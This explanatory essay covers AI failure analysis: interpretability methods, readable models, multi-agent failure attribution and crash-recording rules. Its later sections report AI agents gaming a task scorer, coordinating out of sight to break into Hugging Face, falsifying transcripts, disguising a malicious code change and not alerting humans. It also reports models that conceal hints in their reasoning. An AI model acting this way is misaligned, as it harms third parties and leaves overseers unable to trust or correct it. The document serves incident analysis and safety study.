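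The three checks compare the text with the scores, so a text could pass them all and still misdescribe how the stack reached its decision. Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model. An applicant who disputed Phi-2's text would be disputing a paraphrase of the average of two approximations.

### Tests against a known answer

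People who defend these methods point out that engineers mainly use them to find mistakes in data and models. On this view, the fair test is whether the methods reveal a fault the testers already know about. Some of the best evidence comes from LIME's own inventors and is ten years old.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them:

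| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students saw the same photographs twice, and no comparison group saw them again without LIME's explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow the second time anyway. Still, the increase from 12 to 25 is large enough to suggest that the explanations helped.

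Another experiment exposed a fault in real data. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94 percent accurate on its usual test. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was only 57.3 percent accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read the explanations and remove words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites.

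Another test applied LIME to models simple enough to read, which used at most ten words to judge each product review. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words.

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. LIME with its usual settings isn't complete in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The tasks were also easier, because a person can find a shortcut by noticing that snow or "Posting" keeps appearing across many explanations, without working out how the output would respond to a small change in one input. But the known answers were all simple, and finding them doesn't guarantee success with a self-driving car's classifier.

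Engineers could test that directly by training a copy of the car's classifier with a planted shortcut, such as a particular road sign added to every training scene that contains a bicycle, and checking whether the method finds the sign. If it does, they could apply it to the recording of a crash and treat the result as a hypothesis. For Tempe, rerunning the classifier without the bicycle, as suggested earlier, would be more convincing if engineers also tried removing an equally large object elsewhere in the scene. If the label became steady only when the bicycle was removed, that would be much better evidence than a saliency map that the bicycle made the label unstable, though it would not show what in the classifier's training caused this.

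## Do readable models or internal analysis avoid the problem?

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are methods for trying to explain models built only to predict. One alternative is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow without a second model to explain it. Another is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the computations inside a trained network.

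### Three rules that matched a secret score

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that a second model can't explain a black box perfectly, because a model that always matched the black box could replace it. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user usually can't tell which ones.

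Two models can also agree on the output but reach it in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Her objection is about how COMPAS calculates its scores and doesn't show that the scores are fair.

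Rudin compared COMPAS with a model that fits in four lines. A program called CORELS derived it from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
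- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

The analyst chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS can't try every possible list because there are too many, but mathematical shortcuts let it eliminate most of them and find the best one in under a minute.

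Julia Dressel and Hany Farid independently reached a similar result in 2018. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time on the Broward County data, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. Rearrest is probably hard to predict from such records by any method, so a complicated model would be little more accurate than a simple one.

COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. Comparing COMPAS with a short list of rules therefore shows that courts could give up a secret formula without a measured loss of accuracy, but not that such a list can replace a neural network.

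Rudin also cited a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which readable models predicted defaults as well as black boxes did. When she helped forecast failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. The team could interpret the results, which let it find mistakes in its data, and correcting those mistakes helped more than changing the algorithm.

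### Many accurate models, many reasons

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Very different models can often fit the same data almost equally well, as the two epidemic models did earlier. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Rudin argued that if the set of nearly best models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one.

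The same abundance means that equally good models can give different reasons. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers:

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| High debts and a new job | 10 | 9 |
| High debts only | 10 | 5 |
| New job only | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 70 | 1 |

The lender could refuse everyone with high debts, everyone with a new job, only people with both, or anyone with either. Each rule makes 12 mistakes on these records. The first rule, for example, refuses six borrowers who repaid and accepts six who defaulted.

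All four rules refuse an applicant with high debts and a new job. Under the first rule, the applicant would have to reduce the debts to get the loan; under the second, stay longer in the job; under the third, do either; and under the fourth, do both. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant why its rule refused the loan, but these records give the lender no reason to prefer that rule to the other three.

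A few more borrowers could break the tie and change the reason that later applicants receive. Rudin accepts that algorithms can be unstable in this way, but she sees an advantage in it because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them.

The Rashomon effect matters less to someone investigating a failure, because only one of the possible models was running when the failure happened. A readable model's reason for a decision is a fact about that model. It misleads people who treat it as a fact about borrowers in general or expect a retrained model to keep it. Opaque models have the same problem, though less visibly. Madsen and colleagues note that two networks with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

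### Readable networks for pictures and text

Short rules work well on tables because each column, such as age or debt, means something to a person, but a single pixel in an image doesn't. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images and suggests imitating bird experts, who explain an identification by pointing to parts of the picture.

During training, the prototype network built by Rudin's group selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. These comparisons, unlike a saliency map, are part of the calculation that produces the label. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks her group built them from.

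However, a learned network still computes how similar two parts are. If Uber's classifier had worked this way and had matched the pedestrian's bicycle wheel to a prototype of a car wheel, investigators would have known which comparison went wrong, but not why the network gave the two wheels a high similarity score.

Readable models are even harder to use for language. Leonelli writes that Rudin's advice dates from a time when people could choose between a readable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Madsen and colleagues tried to make the language model itself more readable with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

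A language model normally turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to calculate a score for every token it might produce. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts, so that the score for a token y is

score(y) = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, each with a name and a description, which an automatic system used to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The unknown concepts are patterns the model learned without labels, and the remainder is whatever the first two parts leave out.

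Suppose the token "wheel" has a score of 6. The concept "cycling" might contribute 2.5, "road safety" 1, the unknown concepts 2 and the remainder 0.5. Removing "cycling" from the sum would lower the score to exactly 3.5. An engineer can also suppress a concept and check whether the output changes as expected, without retraining the model.

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. A model trained with less computation would normally score lower anyway, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. A more direct test compared smaller models with and without the concept step over a thousandfold range of computation. The step slightly worsened performance, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling's own loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.72,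 slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models. The results are encouraging for models of this size, but the study didn't test much larger ones.

The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" may suggest. The three parts add up exactly by definition, and would do so even if the remainder accounted for the whole score. The more important result is that the concepts accounted for about 88 percent of the size of the scores, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no names. The names of the known concepts can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A language model rated how well concepts' names matched the words those concepts promoted, and its average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

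The exact sum also covers only the last step, from concepts to words. A large, ordinary network still determines how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model. To connect the output to the prompt, they use Integrated Gradients with a hidden word as the baseline. This avoids an unfamiliar baseline, but the method may still have its other weaknesses. Steerling can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but those passages may not have caused it.

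### Tracing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability can in principle be applied to any network whose weights are available, including one that nobody designed to be readable. A major obstacle is that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way round this. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Their method has six steps:

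1. Train a replacement model. It imitates the original but uses "features" in place of neurons. Here a feature is an internal unit, not an input, and only a few are active at a time. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. Name the features. Researchers read passages that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Texas".
3. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original. The outputs now match exactly.
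4. Draw an attribution graph. Each arrow's strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2.
5. Remove the weaker parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and about 80 percent of the behaviour the graph explained.
6. Intervene in the original model. The researchers strengthen or weaken features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

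The last step is essential because the replacement may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. Without the error terms from step 3, the best replacement for a small research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These terms correct the mismatch, but nobody can interpret them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. The graph contained both a direct route and a route through "Texas". The researchers then changed the features inside the original model:

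| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Weaken "Dallas" | Another state's capital |
| Weaken "say a capital" | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last result is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because the original model gave the particular new answer that the graph predicted. A feature attribution could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but not "Texas", which isn't in the prompt.

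Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes attention patterns as given, without explaining them. When a model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly through attention.

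Some of the checks are also less independent than they look, because the interventions hold the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

Each graph also explains only one token, so explaining a reply of a few hundred words would take hundreds of graphs. Even after step 5, a graph often has tens of thousands of arrows. An investigator would already need to know which word to examine.

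### New tools and doubts in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can use the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this and said the graphs partly reveal a model's steps.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They calculated how a small change at each layer of a model would affect its later output, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses this average to turn the model's internal state at one moment into a ranked list of words that the state makes more likely, now or later. They call the patterns corresponding to these words the J-space.

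The lists can include words that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, its list included "fake" and "injection", although its reply did not necessarily mention either. The lens also revealed signs of hidden aims in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, such as "secretly" and "trick" in the lists for a model trained to write malicious code. As with LIME's snow test, the researchers knew about the fault beforehand.

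An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows both the tool's value and its limits. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The pattern controlled the model's answer about the language but not the language it wrote in.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in any layer. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. An investigator who finds no suspicious words in the lens's lists therefore can't conclude that nothing went wrong. The lens also recognises only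 concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings don't rest on Anthropic's work alone.

Other researchers doubt that the features such tools find are the units a network uses. Madsen and colleagues, who are developing a rival approach, cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues of sparse autoencoders, which, like replacement models, break a network's internal state down into features. In that study, retraining the autoencoders from a different random starting point produced different features. Versions with random components also did as well as fully trained ones on two common kinds of test.

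These results resemble the Rashomon effect, except that the competing accounts here describe the same network. They are a good reason not to trust a feature just because its label sounds convincing. They are weaker evidence against the Dallas result, because the researchers changed the original model and got the answer they had predicted. Another set of features might describe the same step differently, but it would still have to explain the answer "Sacramento".

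### A readable part in an opaque system

COMPAS is part of a layered system. People enter answers in a long questionnaire, the software calculates a score, and a judge considers the score alongside other information. Rudin notes that typing mistakes seem to be common. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the chance falls to about 3 percent.

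A readable score also helps judges. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With the four-line list, they could see the omission. Simplicity reduces some failures between layers, though the list wouldn't show that someone had entered four prior offences instead of one.

In the Tempe investigation, a perfectly readable classifier could have shown why the pedestrian's label kept changing, but not that a new label erased her earlier positions or that the software held back its braking. Investigators found both problems in other components, without understanding the classifier.

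Internal analysis could draw attention to the wrong component. In Neumann and Singh's example of a workplace chatbot, a circuit traced in the language model might correctly show how the word "crisis" in its input led to the alarming reply. But the model would have worked as intended, and the mistake would be in the outside service that misjudged the employee's stress. The circuit would still be useful if it prompted an investigator to ask where the word came from.

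One remedy is to make the connections between components readable, even if some components are not. The Tempe timeline was possible because Uber's programs passed one another labels, positions and predicted paths that people could understand. A single network that went directly from sensor readings to steering commands might produce no such record. However, readable connections can discard information that the next component may need. A label such as "other", for example, omits most of what the classifier detected about an object's shape.

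Leonelli proposes connecting language models through a readable network. In a system that decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit, one language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would check the facts for consistency and calculate the result. If two facts conflicted, the network would send a question back to the language model. Another language model would put the result into words. An applicant could challenge a particular fact or link in the diagram.

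The weak point is the first step, in which a language model translates documents into variables for a Bayesian network. If the language model misread an income of £12,000 as £21,000 and both figures were plausible, the network would calculate correctly from the wrong number. Leonelli describes this translation as the most uncertain part of the design and hasn't shown that it works in practice. Someone who kept the original documents could at least compare them with the extracted facts.

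Interventions can also test a suspected cause across several layers. In the Tempe case, engineers could replay the recording through the old software but fix the woman's label as "pedestrian" throughout, so that the predictor could use her movement. If the car braked in time, the unstable label would pass the counterfactual test as a cause, and the engineers would have reason to look inside the classifier to find out why the label kept changing. If the car still hit her, they could check the predictor and the braking rules first, without tracing any circuits.

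## Can a failure be traced through a group of AI agents?

Uber's programs passed one another labels and positions that people could read, which made the Tempe crash much easier to investigate. AI agents working in a group write to one another in ordinary language. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In a group, one agent may plan the work, another search the web and a third check the result. Many agents also write out their reasoning before each action. An investigator can therefore often read what each agent received, what it sent on and the reasons it gave for its actions.

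However, the record may be far too long for anyone to read, and the stated reason may not be the real one.

### Which agent, and at which step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure in such a record. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of agent groups failing to answer practical questions. In 126 of the logs, a program had automatically assembled the group for that one question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

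Three experts read the logs and named the agent responsible for each failure, the step where it made the decisive error, and the reason. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

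Suppose a group has to find out how many of a town's five cheapest hotels have a pool:

| Step | Mistake | Result if this step and all later ones are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner misspells the town's name, but the search engine corrects it | Success |
| 2 | The searcher sorts the hotels by rating instead of price | Success |
| 5 | The checker miscounts the pools | Failure, because the hotels are wrong |

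Correcting only step 2 or only step 5 would still leave a wrong answer, so an ordinary counterfactual test would identify neither as a cause, as with the two failed sensors. Correcting the later steps as well solves this problem and identifies step 2. Taken literally, though, the definition selects the harmless spelling mistake in step 1, because it is the earliest mistake that qualifies. The experts avoided such results by choosing the most serious mistakes, but that required judgement. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled these through discussion. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

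Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using language models to find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77 percent of the time.

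These results are averages over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the figures are more useful as a baseline than as an estimate of what is possible now.

### Are the newer tests comparable?

Two methods from 2026 can be compared with this baseline because their developers tested them on the same 184 logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a method that turns the log into a diagram of which steps influenced which others, and compares it with eight alternatives. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a model that learns from invented failures. To create them, a language model takes a real failed run and writes a different failed run for the same question, labelled with the agent and step to blame. This makes it easy to produce many labelled examples,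 but the invented mistakes may be more obvious than the ones agents really make.

Small differences between methods mean little, even on the same logs. Each of the 58 Magentic-One logs accounts for 1.7 percentage points of a method's score, and a method that found the right step in a quarter of them would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A fair comparison also has to use the same language model for every method and either give all of them the correct answer or withhold it from all of them.

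Scores on other benchmarks aren't comparable with these. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports agent-level and step-level accuracy, but on its own set of failed runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) differs more from Who&When because it allows for several expert views of the same failure. This seems to suit the problem better. In the hotel example, an engineer might reasonably blame the checker for not noticing that the list was in the wrong order. A benchmark with one correct answer would mark that diagnosis wrong, although it might lead to a useful repair.

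### Does the written reasoning give the real reason?

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. Researchers test its faithfulness by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

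Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and corrected for answers that would have changed anyway. Suppose each question has four options. Of the answers that didn't already match the hint, 40 percent switch to the hinted option after the hint is given, and 8 percent switch to one of the two remaining options. Chance alone would then move about 4 percent to the hinted option, so the hint explains about 90 percent of the switches to that option. If the model mentions the hint in 18 percent of those switches, its corrected score is 18 / 0.9, or 20 percent.

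Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 percent on average and DeepSeek R1 scored 39 percent, so both models usually left out a hint that had changed their answer. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

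A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so these tests may understate how much its written reasoning would reveal about a complicated failure. In August 2025 researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that took some work to use. The models' reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used the hint. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, measured how well one model could detect another's misbehaviour. The monitoring model did considerably better when it could read the other's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped.

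An investigator can therefore learn a lot about an elaborate plan from the reasoning of the agent that carried it out. That reasoning is much weaker evidence about influences the agent doesn't need to reason through, such as other agents' decisions to join a plan.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

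Neither company knew at first who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

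OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their joint report and OpenAI's own both appeared on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the joint report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

### A record too long to read

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens.

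The messages were in a kind of English that was hard to understand out of context. The first one on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent had concluded that its target program discarded the output it needed, and it was asking for suggestions. Many messages included the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators thought was a stage of a project until they learned on their last visit that it was an agent's name.

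The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

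With the larger set, the investigators repeated the test on 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent or its program, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. One miss in 100 supports a figure of about 95 percent, but not much more. Some transcripts were cut short or had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of the activity.

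The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them again, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. Where an agent had rarely checked the time, an estimate could be off by hours. The estimates were accurate enough to follow a break-in that lasted days, but the Tempe investigators could follow the car's software to a tenth of a second.

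### Agents investigating agents

The investigators couldn't read most of this material themselves, so they gave it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. They rated what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

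Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

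GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5 percent of the agents involved. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, since that model would be less likely to share the same biases.

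The falsified entries are a problem the crash investigations did not have. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that didn't match what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They thought larger falsifications were unlikely, because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts too, but they couldn't rule out larger ones.

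### How the investigators inferred motives

To find out why agents joined the break-in, the investigators took 100 that had joined in the busiest hour and had analysis agents label the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, the program that graded the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
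| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators hadn't had time to check the labels in detail. They also noted that the two reasons were hard to separate, because an agent might look for another attempt's record to see how the scorer had handled it.

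The agents' actions independently support the first reason. They had been studying the scorer for days before the break-in. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would let other agents learn how the scorer worked. The purpose of those experiments is clear without having to trust a chain of thought.

The evidence about helping others is less consistent. Wijk and colleagues describe a general tendency to help other agents and quote several that put the group first, but only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining. Agents may have taken cooperation for granted and not written it down, or the analysis agents may have picked unusually striking quotations. The hint experiments are a reason to take the first explanation seriously.

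The transcripts also contain a mistaken assumption that explains much of the agents' behaviour. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would accept. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. Instead, the agents spent most of their later effort trying to fool the check they expected.

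### What they could not establish

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can examine by hand. They don't know why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the break-in, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. But they warn that their searches could have missed rare cases of more serious deception.

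They also couldn't run a counterfactual test. The impossible tasks, the shared service and the mistaken belief about the scorer all seem to have contributed, and an investigator would want to remove each one and rerun the agents many times, because their behaviour varies between runs. But OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, though it prevented the most informative experiment.

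The origin of the behaviour is also unexplained. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of this training took place while agents were already using an earlier, unplanned message board. Training may have rewarded the model for looking for such boards, but neither report tests this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

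Most of what the public knows about why the organisation allowed this comes from OpenAI's own account. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI found signs of a serious intrusion, made repairs, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. It says the importance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

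OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Both descriptions fit the dates. As in Tempe, people could have prevented the harm without understanding the model's weights, because they already had evidence that agents were communicating and getting past their restrictions.

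### Six days on site

The METR and Redwood report appeared 44 days after the break-in ended, far sooner than the NTSB's report on Tempe, but the two inquiries had different access and covered different ground:

| | Tempe crash (NTSB) | Toyota electronics (NASA) | Hugging Face (METR and Redwood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 months from crash to report | About 10 months of study | Six days on site |
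| Main evidence | Uber's recording of one car | Source code, test cars and warranty records | Transcripts and messages from about 1,200 agents |
| Evidence from outside the company | Volvo's modules, phone records, police tests | Cars and complaints from owners | Hugging Face's published timeline |
| Company's safety management | Examined | Not examined | Excluded |
| Control over publication | NTSB | NHTSA blacked out parts | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

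The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote and removed some technical details. Wijk and colleagues say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

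They also say they were aware while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and disclosing this is to their credit, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about being invited back.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter criticized OpenAI, not the investigators, and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The comparison is fair for the choice of questions and control over the text. The two kinds of investigation differ less in their access to evidence, since the NTSB also depended on Uber for its record of what the software had done. OpenAI did respond when the tracing test showed that most of the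 relevant transcripts were missing. The investigators could run that test only because they had the whole message board to compare with the transcripts OpenAI had chosen.

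## What records and laws make a failure explainable later?

Investigators can't create a record like the agents' message board after a failure. A system's designers decide what it will save, sometimes years earlier and with no accident in mind. Two NTSB inquiries from 2026 show how much those decisions matter.

### Two Fords that saved too little

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on highways. The driver can take their hands off the wheel but is supposed to watch the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72 mph. The two crashes killed three people. The surviving data show no braking or steering by the driver or the software before either impact.

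According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing, and investigators never found out why the data was missing. The BlueCruise data the car had sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the crash. The driver-monitoring system did save its last five seconds of data, which showed that the driver had looked at the road for a total of one second.

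The Philadelphia module worked, but it was designed to keep only the last two seconds before impact, during which the Ford travelled about 65 metres. Another car had just swerved around the stopped cars, and investigators wanted to know whether it had hidden them from the Ford until then. The recording was too short to answer this properly.

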